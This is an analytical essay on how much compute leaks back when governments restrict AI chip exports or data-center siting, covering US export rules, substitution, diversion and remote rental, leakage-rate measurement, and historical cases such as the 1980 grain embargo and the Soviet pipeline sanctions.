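# Substitution and relocation when a country restricts AI chip sales: evidence from sanctions and data-center siting

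## How AI chips are made, sold and restricted

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) made by the American firm Nvidia. A company's or country's compute, the amount of computation it has available for this work, depends mostly on how many AI chips it can get and how good they are. Governments have begun to restrict the chips for that reason. Since October 2022 the United States has blocked sales of the most capable chips to China. Some other governments have limited new data centers within their borders.

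Restrictions on chip sales and on data-center siting both tend to remove less compute than they appear to. A buyer who is refused can go to another supplier, use a reseller that doesn't vet customers, or rent chips in a third country. A data center that cannot open in one place may open in another. How much compute is recovered in these ways is a disputed empirical question, and the answer depends largely on who makes the chips and what exactly the law forbids.

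### From design to data center

An Nvidia GPU begins as a design, which engineers draw up with electronic design automation (EDA) software. A handful of firms make this software, and two of the largest, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The chip mainly has to multiply matrices, which is the core operation in AI computation. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) describe how it does so in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Many small processing units work side by side, and inside each of them circuits called Tensor Cores handle whole blocks of numbers at a time. The first version of the Tensor Core, in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one clock cycle, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps at once. Later versions handle larger blocks.

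Nearly all of Nvidia's rivals are also American. AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, though not by enough to affect the market, according to a comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. Nvidia's GPUs remain by far the most widely used for AI, partly because customers who switch to other chips have to give up CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework, and its libraries.

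Nvidia designs its data-center GPUs but owns no chip factory. TSMC of Taiwan makes them as a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares cover all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and cars. Production of AI chips is even more concentrated, and the overall shares don't show how SMIC compares with Samsung in AI chips, because most of SMIC's output belongs to older generations. To make the finest circuits, TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography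 machines, which print patterns onto a silicon wafer with light of very short wavelength. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells them.

A fast processor is not much use if data reaches it too slowly, so chipmakers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), next to it and link them to it through a very wide connection. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken well over three years to double. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue and Samsung, also South Korean, took 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The same article reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics,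 that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The American firm Micron had about 18% in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one component. It matters more than it once did because lithography machines can expose only a limited area at a time, which limits the size of a die, the single piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Nvidia reached this limit and, from its Blackwell generation of 2024, joins two dies into one GPU. TSMC does much of this packaging itself. A company without access to the newest factories can also join several older dies to imitate one better chip. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists this among the ways around the controls.

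The finished GPU then goes onto a board with several others, linked by NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of the servers that hold these boards, often at plants outside Taiwan. The servers then go into data centers, buildings with power and cooling for thousands of these machines. The US Congressional Research Service names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the top data-center operators worldwide.

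A GPU may pass through four or five countries before it is used, and the United States may not be one of them. But nearly every chokepoint in the supply chain is in the United States or a country that works with it, and Washington has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own. The United States also depends on China for gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, and China has restricted their export in retaliation. In July 2025 the US government dropped a weeks-old license requirement on EDA software for China after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

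### Two kinds of restriction

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods abroad without a government license. In October 2022 the United States imposed one on two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the H100. A Chinese cloud company with the money, a building and a willing seller still could not get H100s if the seller had no license to export them. The country that imposes an export control is the restricting country, and the country denied the goods is the embargoed country.

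Under an installation limit, a government caps or stops new data centers or AI chips in its own country. Singapore, short of land and electricity, stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began taking applications again in 2022. Singapore is small, so a similar limit in the United States, where the biggest buyers of AI chips have their headquarters, would leave far more hardware to be installed elsewhere.

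An installation limit is harder to cheat than an export control but much easier to avoid by moving abroad. An export control binds sellers whom the restricting country can prosecute, but it targets foreign buyers who have strong reasons to evade it and whom the country's inspectors can rarely visit. An installation limit applies to domestic firms, which the courts can reach, and a large data center is hard to hide from the electricity company. However, these firms can legally own the chips and install them in any host country, meaning a third country that takes in displaced chips, data centers or firms.

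### The legal tools

Almost all the detailed law on AI chips is American, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Department of Commerce writes most of it. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The act applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

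The basic tool for restricting chip sales is the license requirement. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and whether an AI chip falls under it depends on the chip's performance. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

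Whether a license requirement amounts to a ban in practice depends on the policy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follows when it reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS rejects applications unless there is an unusual reason to allow the sale, and some lawyers describe this as effectively a ban. Under a "presumption of approval", it grants them by default. Case-by-case review lies between the two, and the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies it to H200-class chips for China. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this relaxation cuts the performance gap the controls had created between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6:1 to 3.54:1. The second figure assumes that BIS grants the licenses.

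When export controls set a numerical threshold, chipmakers can design products that fall just below it. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 control with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later, BIS extended the control to cover such chips by basing it on total processing performance and performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size. Nvidia then released the H20, which had fewer cores but fast memory, making it well suited to running already trained models. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Chinese memory maker also reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall under the 2022 limits.

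A second tool, the Entity List, targets firms instead of goods. It is BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and people whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a license to supply them with controlled items. Huawei and SMIC are both on it. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved research teams and design capabilities along with it. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls to affiliates of listed firms, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended this change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

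US export rules group countries by how much the United States trusts them. The most important group here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) required a license to send AI chips to D:5 and to two wider groups, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not to close allies. License applications had a presumption of approval for the wider groups and a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau.

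Since 17 November 2023, license requirements for AI chip sales have depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as the shipping address. A license is required when the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this rule.

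A GPU made in Taiwan and shipped to Shenzhen never enters the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, and in October 2022 it applied the same idea to advanced computing. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) counts more than a dozen versions, some for particular countries and others for particular companies or goods. A foundry could escape them only by removing American tools and software from its production lines, which is not yet practical for the most advanced chips. A similar rule would be far weaker if imposed by a country whose technology foreign factories could do without.

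These controls are weakest where they depend on what the seller knew. Shipping a listed chip to a forbidden country, or to a firm on the Entity List, breaks the law whatever the seller believed. But several of the rules about end uses apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. Morgan Lewis points to warning signs from BIS guidance, such as a customer that will not disclose where its parent company is headquartered, or a data center that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the servers it is ordering. Exporters who ignore such signs risk penalties. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay over $140 million for selling design tools to a Chinese military university. The sales took place between 2015 and 2021, so the penalty came too late to keep the tools from the university.

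### US chip controls from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS issues most of these measures as interim final rules, which take effect before the public has had its say. Industry has complained about that. BIS replied in the 2023 rule that a six-month delay to the first controls would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. The main steps, which the Congressional Research Service tabulates up to September 2025, are these:

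- October 2022: BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China and widens the foreign direct product rule.
- January 2023: BIS adds Macau.
- October 2023: BIS extends the requirement to chips designed to slip under the first thresholds, to more countries, and to companies with headquarters in embargoed countries.
- October 2024: BIS opens its program of pre-approved buyers, called validated end users, to data centers around the world.
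- December 2024: BIS brings HBM and more chipmaking equipment under control and adds 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and separately imposes new checks on foundries and chip packagers.
- March 2025: BIS adds 42 Chinese entities to the Entity List.
- April 2025: The US government tells Nvidia that the H20 now needs a license for China.
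- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warns that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips violates US export controls.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS revokes the pre-approved status of Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China and extends its controls to affiliates of listed firms.
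- November 2025: BIS suspends the extension to affiliates for a year.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the government.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters test still covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
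- November 2026: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brings foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers under control, adds license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend toward tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". This unevenness makes it hard to measure what a control achieved. Nvidia's H20, for example, went from freely exportable to restricted to approved within about four months. China's internet regulator then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A drop in Nvidia's sales to China after the summer of 2025 therefore cannot be attributed to American controls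 alone.

### Four answers to one refused sale

Suppose a company in Shenzhen orders a thousand of Nvidia's best GPUs and BIS refuses the license.

Substitution means replacing a restricted product with one from another supplier, including a domestic one. For a Chinese company that can't buy restricted AI chips, the obvious substitute is Huawei's Ascend. The company will probably need more Ascend chips to do the same work, and will have to rework software written for CUDA. Many Chinese buyers are already switching to domestic chips. TrendForce projects that domestic products will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the controls have shrunk that market, so half of it may replace less of the lost computing power than the percentage suggests.

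A company that is barred from buying certain AI chips can still use them through diversion or remote access. In diversion, controlled goods reach a forbidden user after an apparently lawful sale. For example, a trading firm in Singapore orders servers for a data center in Malaysia, with the proper paperwork, and the servers are then shipped on to Shenzhen. With remote access, the servers stay in Malaysia and the company pays by the hour to use the chips over a network. Megaspeed, a firm based in Singapore, sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Diversion and remote access are hard to tell apart from the outside because both begin with an apparently lawful shipment to a data center.

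Relocation, which means moving data centers, firms or production to a place where the restriction does not apply, is the least convenient option for this company. A subsidiary in Malaysia with its own data center would not avoid the restriction, because the headquarters test depends on where the parent company is headquartered. The company would have to move its headquarters and ultimate ownership out of China, which is a lot to give up for a thousand GPUs.

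Suppose instead that the buyer's own government refuses to let the thousand GPUs be installed in a data center at home, under an installation limit. Switching suppliers wouldn't help, because Huawei's chips would need the same permit as Nvidia's. Smuggling in the servers would be hard to hide, because the building would draw a megawatt or more. But the company can legally put the same chips in a data center across the border, and its engineers can log in to them much as they would if the machines were across town.

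## Measuring how much of a restriction is undone

The company in Shenzhen may recover nearly all the computing power that BIS refused it, or hardly any. The leakage rate puts a figure on this. It is the share of the compute removed by a restriction that comes back by other routes, and the fraction depends on the kind of restriction:

- Export control: extra compute the embargoed country gains by other routes ÷ compute withheld from it.
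- Installation limit: extra compute installed abroad ÷ compute not installed at home.

At 0% the restriction removes as much compute as it appears to. At 100% it removes none, though it may still raise costs.

Under an export control, only the embargoed country's gains count as leakage. If Nvidia sells the blocked GPUs to a company in Texas instead, there is no leakage. Under a limit on domestic installations, every GPU that goes abroad instead counts, regardless of which country it goes to or who owns it. This leakage matters to a government that wants less AI compute in the world, but not to one that only wants to spare its own power grid.

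Chips differ so much in performance that both fractions need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, converts each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910B is worth about a third of an H100 and the newer 910C about three quarters. Nvidia's H20 is worth only 0.15, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought therefore count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. In a unit suited to running models, those sales would be several times larger, and any leakage rate that included them would also change.

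### Carbon leakage as a precedent

Climate economists have long used the same kind of ratio. The UN's climate panel, IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries acting to cut them, divided by the fall inside those countries. It attributes leakage partly to production moving to places with laxer rules, and partly to weaker fuel demand in the acting countries, which lowers fuel prices and leads other countries to burn more.

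Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, estimated the ratio for carbon emissions from changes in energy prices across 38 countries and 21 sectors. The average leakage rate was 25%, so a cut of 100 tons at home went with a rise of 25 tons abroad. The rate was about 7% for the United States and 44% for Luxembourg. Most of the difference comes from trade. Exports accounted for about 9% of covered emissions in the United States and 65% in Luxembourg. The low American figure is a poor guide to data centers because they can serve distant users over a network.

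Other estimates vary widely. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) found a median of about 3% but an average of 14% across countries and manufacturing sectors, because a few sectors leak heavily. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modeling studies with results from −8% to 90% and a mean of 27%. Leakage was nearly five percentage points lower for each additional tenth of the world's emissions that the policy covered. A chip restriction should likewise leak less if more supplier or host countries join it.

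A negative rate means emissions abroad fell too, for instance because clean technology spread. A rate above 100%, which Misch and Wingender report from one earlier model, means the policy backfired. An export control would backfire if it led the embargoed country to build so many of its own chips that it ended up with more compute than it would have had under free trade.

Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, applied the idea of carbon leakage to data centers and knew of no earlier study that had. They expect only moderate leakage from carbon pricing, because electricity is at most a third of the cost of owning and running a data center and operators can pass higher prices on to customers. One expert told them that even Europe's energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 had not driven much computing out of the region. Leakage from installation limits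 is probably higher, because they can make a data center illegal rather than just more expensive. A firm that would pay 10% more to stay may not have that option under a cap.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A restricting country withholds 100 units of compute, where one unit is the output of one restricted chip. The embargoed country responds by making 30 extra chips of its own, each with half the performance of a restricted chip, which gives it 15 units. It gets another 10 units through diversion and 25 by renting chips abroad. The country has recovered 50 of the 100 units, so the leakage rate is 50%.

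Now the restricting country closes the rental route. If the renters give up, leakage falls to 25%. If half of their demand moves to another route, that route supplies 12.5 more units and leakage is 37.5%. The last column shows the case where this half moves to diversion.

| Route | Rental open | Rental closed, no demand moves | Rental closed, half moves to diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 15 | 15 | 15 |
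| Diversion | 10 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Rental | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Leakage rate | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

Rental supplied half of the recovered compute in this example, but ending rental removed only a quarter of the leakage in the last column. Diversion more than doubled, although the smuggling laws had not changed. If the displaced renters had turned to domestic chips instead, they would have needed 25 more, which the country's factories might not have been able to supply.

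In 2025, some Chinese buyers seem to have turned to smuggled chips when they couldn't buy the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, while the United States was blocking H20 sales. Gray-market demand appeared to fall when the United States lifted the block. How much of the lost H20 demand moved to smuggled chips is unknown.

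### Which gains count

The leakage rate should include only gains that the restriction caused. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from domestic chips and just over a million from remote access. Counting all of the last three as leakage would overstate it, because China would have had access to many of those chips without the restriction. Huawei was selling AI chips before October 2022, and a Chinese company with users in Southeast Asia has reasons to rent servers there whatever American law requires. Smuggling is the easiest to attribute to the restriction, because few people would smuggle a chip they could buy legally.

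Legal imports can also be a response to the controls, since Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese firms would have bought 100 units of unrestricted chips. Under the controls, they buy 20 units of H20s and recover 40 by other routes. If the H20s count as a recovery route, leakage is 60 out of 100, or 60%. If they count as compute that was never withheld, leakage is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Either method is fine, but figures should only be compared if they use the same one.

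The compute withheld is harder to measure, because it depends on a counterfactual: how much China would have had without the controls. The quantities are related as follows:

actual compute = counterfactual compute − compute withheld + compute recovered

If ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is the actual figure and 1 million of it is recovered compute, China would have had 1.8 million without that recovery. If it would have had 4 million without the controls, they withheld 2.2 million and leakage is 45%. If it would have had 6 million, they withheld 4.2 million and leakage is 24%. Which counterfactual is closer to the truth can't be determined from sales records.

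We can't estimate how much AI compute China would have bought without the controls from its current share, because the controls helped to produce that share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Older purchases quickly become a poor baseline because the market is growing so fast. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If Chinese demand would have grown at the same rate, a baseline fixed at 2024 purchases would be too low by a factor of about six by 2026.

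Even the actual figure is uncertain. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article works backward from the computing that Chinese AI models need and reaches nearly the same total, but its result depends on an assumption about what share of China's chips is running at any moment. The central assumption is 20%, and changing it by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents.

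Sales can fall short partly for reasons other than American controls, as happened with the H20 in 2025. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China even though it had American approval (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Attributing the whole shortfall to American controls would overstate the compute withheld and understate the leakage rate.

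Economists usually estimate what would have happened without a policy by finding a comparison group. In *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?*, Freund, Mattoo and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese goods that the United States put tariffs on in 2018 and 2019 with those it did not. China's exports lagged behind other countries' only in the tariffed goods, which suggests the tariffs were the cause. China's share of US imports fell from about 22% to 16% between 2017 and 2022, and Vietnam gained the most. Freund and colleagues warn that such gains may have nothing to do with China, since a country's exports can grow in products that China doesn't export.

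That method works poorly for AI chips. Buyers who can't get controlled chips turn to uncontrolled ones, so the control affects both groups being compared. There are also few chip models to compare, and BIS has repeatedly changed which ones are controlled.

A leakage rate can also be meaningless when a restriction has little effect. Misch and Wingender point out that if a policy hardly changes domestic emissions, the ratio can take almost any value because its denominator is close to zero. The 2022 chip controls came close to this. ChinaTalk counts each H800 sold to China as a full H100, since only the speed of the links between chips was lower. By that measure, a buyer who switched from the H100 to the H800 had no lost compute to recover.

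### Why leakage tends to grow with time

Buyers and suppliers need time to adjust. Economists measure their response with the trade elasticity, the percentage by which trade changes when a tariff raises the cost of a good by 1%. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) estimated it from data on 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories between 1995 and 2018. The elasticity was −0.76 one year after a tariff change and reached about −2 after seven to ten years, so the same tariff reduced trade more than two and a half times as much in the long run.

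A government may raise a tariff because imports are surging, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. To get around this, Boehm and colleagues used the rule that members of the World Trade Organization must normally charge one another the same tariff. When a country changes that tariff, its smaller suppliers are affected by a decision that probably had nothing to do with them. The study compared them with suppliers whose trade agreements exempt them from the tariff, so the estimates largely capture buyers moving from one foreign supplier to another. Long-run values ranged from −0.75 to −5 across broad product groups, so the average is a poor guide to chips in particular. A refused license also differs from a tariff because the buyer cannot get around it by paying more. The finding that adjustment is slow is more useful for AI chips than the exact numbers.

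Boehm and colleagues attribute the delay to costs that rise steeply when exporters try to adjust quickly. Chips are similar in that a company can rent existing capacity within days, but building a data center takes a year or more and building a chip industry takes much longer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes earlier research on compute governance predicting smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud rental in the short term, and larger numbers of weaker chips in the medium term. Schmid and colleagues also distinguish between data-center workloads, which can shift at once, and investment, which moves over years.

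Some writers conclude that controls gain only a little time. Del Sozzo and colleagues see little evidence, current or historical, that the performance gap will last long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the controls led to stockpiling, cloud workarounds and faster domestic innovation in China. Both may be right that these routes will expand, but the leakage rate rises only if they expand faster than the compute being withheld. Suppose a control withholds 100 units in its first year and other routes recover 50. If the amount withheld then grows 2.5 times a year, in line with the world market, and the amount recovered only doubles, leakage falls to 40% in the second year and 32% in the third. Most trade elasticities are estimated from goods that improve and multiply much more slowly than AI chips.

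### When chips are scarce

When chips are scarce, refusing an order costs the seller little because another customer buys the chips right away, but when there is spare supply, the seller loses the sale.

AI chips are in short supply in late 2026. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that supply would remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). Betz puts Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter before it stopped shipping them, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue Nvidia reported for that quarter. The company forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, up from $115.8 billion, assuming no data-center chip sales to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook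 to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

Even in a shortage, sellers can lose money on a product built for one market. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the controls cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. The H20 probably explains part of this loss, since Nvidia designed it to comply with the limits on sales to China, and it has little appeal to buyers who can get a better chip. Nvidia can use future factory capacity for other products, but it can't turn finished H20s into H200s.

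When chips are scarce, an export control probably leaks less, because smugglers and Chinese renters have to outbid everyone else for them. But if a cloud company in Malaysia buys the refused chips and rents them to Chinese firms, the refusal has increased the supply of chips for rent.

A chip shortage has the opposite effect on an installation limit, because it increases leakage. If buyers are waiting for every chip that factories can make, a chip that a company may not install at home goes to a buyer abroad, even if the company moves none of its own projects. Leakage can then approach 100% if other countries have the buildings and electricity. When chip supply is not tight, chipmakers may respond to a blocked project by making fewer chips, and leakage depends on how many firms move their projects abroad. But the shortage will eventually end, and if a large country kept its limit for years,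 chipmakers would expect fewer sales and might build fewer factories. Leakage from an installation limit could therefore start high and then fall.

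## When other supplier countries fill the gap

A buyer who loses one supplier usually looks for another in a country that has not joined the restriction. In 1980 the Soviet Union replaced about half of its lost American grain this way. Chinese buyers of AI chips have found this much harder, because Nvidia's closest rivals are also American and the foreign direct product rule covers foundries abroad. Buyers of chipmaking tools had more foreign options, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important tools and their governments joined the American controls only in 2023.

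### How one seller replaces another

When a country stops exporting a machine to a rival, the rival's factories have to find a company in another country that makes something similar. To supply them, that company has to run its factory harder, build another, or divert machines from existing customers, and it will probably charge more. The replacement must also work with everything the buyer already owns. Compatibility is trivial for wheat, but a company that gives up Nvidia's chips may have to rewrite years of software.

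The new seller also has to be willing to take the order. A machine with American parts may fall under American export law wherever it comes from, and a company that sells it in violation of that law risks losing access to those parts.

A rival supplier can sometimes fill the gap without spare capacity by redirecting its existing sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States sells 5 million tons of grain a year to the Soviet Union and Argentina sells 5 million to Spain. If the United States stops selling to the Soviet Union, Argentina can send its grain there and Spain can buy American grain instead. The Soviet Union's only loss is some extra freight costs. A maker of AI chips outside American control could likewise redirect its chips to China while its other customers buy from Nvidia. The swap works only if the products are interchangeable and the restricting country keeps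 selling to everyone else.

### The grain embargo of 1980

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped 17 million of the 25 million tons of grain that the United States had offered to sell the Soviet Union for the year from October 1979. He let the other 8 million tons go ahead, which was the annual amount allowed under an existing agreement.

Other exporters were well placed to replace American grain. Several countries export wheat and corn, one country's grain is much like another's, and American law had little control over what foreign farmers grew. The other big exporters met American officials eight days after the announcement. According to the CIA's *USSR* (1981), none agreed to cut its sales, though they said they would not replace the American grain. Argentina soon made clear it would not cooperate. The others promised only to keep to "traditional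 or historic levels", which in practice meant at least as much as in any earlier year.

The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union replaced about 8.6 million of the 17 million tons of embargoed grain, a leakage rate of roughly 50%. Argentina, Canada and Australia supplied three quarters of the replacement. The CIA had expected Argentina to sell the Soviets 3 million tons that year if there were no embargo, but Argentina sold 6 million. Measured from July to June, Argentine sales rose from 1.4 million tons to 5.1 million, and the CIA forecast 8 million for the year after. The embargo did not cause all of this increase, because the 1979 Soviet harvest was terrible and the Soviets would have bought more Argentine grain anyway.

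A rival estimate in The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* is that the Soviet Union replaced about 15 million of the 17 million tons, or 88%. This figure is higher partly because it includes grain that the Soviet Union kept at home by exporting less to its Eastern European allies, who could buy from the West. There is a good case for including this grain, since it did help Soviet livestock, but doing so makes the figure a less direct measure of how much other suppliers sold.

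Transport limited how much American grain the Soviet Union could replace in the first year. Argentina's grain ports are shallower than those on the US Gulf coast, so the same amount of grain needed about twice as many ships, and these clogged Soviet harbors. The CIA doubted that the Soviet Union could have imported much more even if other countries had offered it. Moscow also paid a premium for non-American grain. It drew heavily on its stocks to feed livestock, but meat production still fell by 3% in 1980. The CIA had expected no fall.

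By early 1981 the embargo was losing its effect. The CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would import 34 million tons in the year to September, 6 million more than the year before, whether or not the embargo continued. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) takes a longer view and concludes that the embargo barely changed the level of US or world trade but redirected it, much as in the invented example of Argentina and Spain.

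The new trade outlasted the embargo, though not in full. In 1980 Argentina agreed to sell the Soviet Union 22.5 million tons of corn, sorghum and soybeans between 1981 and 1985. Argentine officials told The Christian Science Monitor that the link was firmly established (*Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner*). But President Reagan had lifted the embargo and ruled out future ones that singled out farm goods, which made the United States a more dependable supplier again. In 1982 Argentine officials went to Moscow hoping for big sales and came home without new commitments (The Christian Science Monitor, *Inside Report (4)*, 1982). Some of Argentina's appeal had apparently come from Soviet fear of another American embargo.

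### Turbines for the Soviet gas pipeline

The United States had a stronger position over the pipeline that the Soviet Union was building to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The pipeline was to run 4,650 kilometers, with 41 compressor stations to push the gas along. Companies in West Germany, Britain and Italy had orders for 120 gas turbines to drive the compressors. Each turbine needed a set of rotors, its spinning parts, and the American company General Electric (GE) was to supply all 120 sets, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982).

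On 30 December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, the Reagan administration banned American sales of oil and gas transmission equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped GE from exporting the rotors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). About 20 sets were already in Europe. The French company Alsthom-Atlantique could also make them under a GE license, and the Soviets had ordered 40 sets from it in November. No other European licensee had the necessary equipment, and the license agreements formally obliged licensees to follow US rules on sales to third countries (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The Soviets therefore had only one other producer to buy from, and its capacity was limited.

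At first Alsthom seemed unlikely to fill the gap. The CIA's *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports* reported that France had said it would not undercut the sanctions and that Alsthom did not plan to invest in more capacity. Then Washington extended the ban to European companies using American technology, even for contracts they had already signed. European governments saw this as an attack on their sovereignty. By August 1982 France and Britain had ordered their firms to deliver, Italy had said its firms would honor their contracts, and West Germany had said it could not stop the firm involved. The extension was supposed to prevent replacement but probably made it more likely, because it gave these governments a reason to defend the contracts.

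The United States did punish some of the companies. It banned exports of American goods and technology to Dresser France and Creusot-Loire when the freighter *Borodine* left Le Havre that month, despite US opposition, with three compressors they had made for the pipeline, according to the newspaper report *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*.

Even with the sanctions, the CIA expected the pipeline to reach nearly full volume in 1987, only about a year late. Gas could start flowing on time in 1984 through older pipelines with spare capacity. The new pipeline could also run without some of its compressors, because gas flow falls by a smaller percentage than compressor power. The Soviets had already switched from American suppliers to Komatsu of Japan for pipelaying machines. Another option was to equip the export pipeline with Soviet-made turbines taken from domestic projects, but this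 could have cut gas deliveries at home by as much as 30 billion cubic meters a year for a year or two.

Reagan lifted the sanctions before the end of 1982, and the Soviets completed the pipeline two years later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Russian Gas Pipeline Could Pose Danger to Europe*. The effect of a lasting ban is therefore unknown. But the dispute shows that rules covering foreign factories, including the foreign direct product rule, work only as long as the factories' own governments let them comply.

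### CoCom and the Toshiba sale

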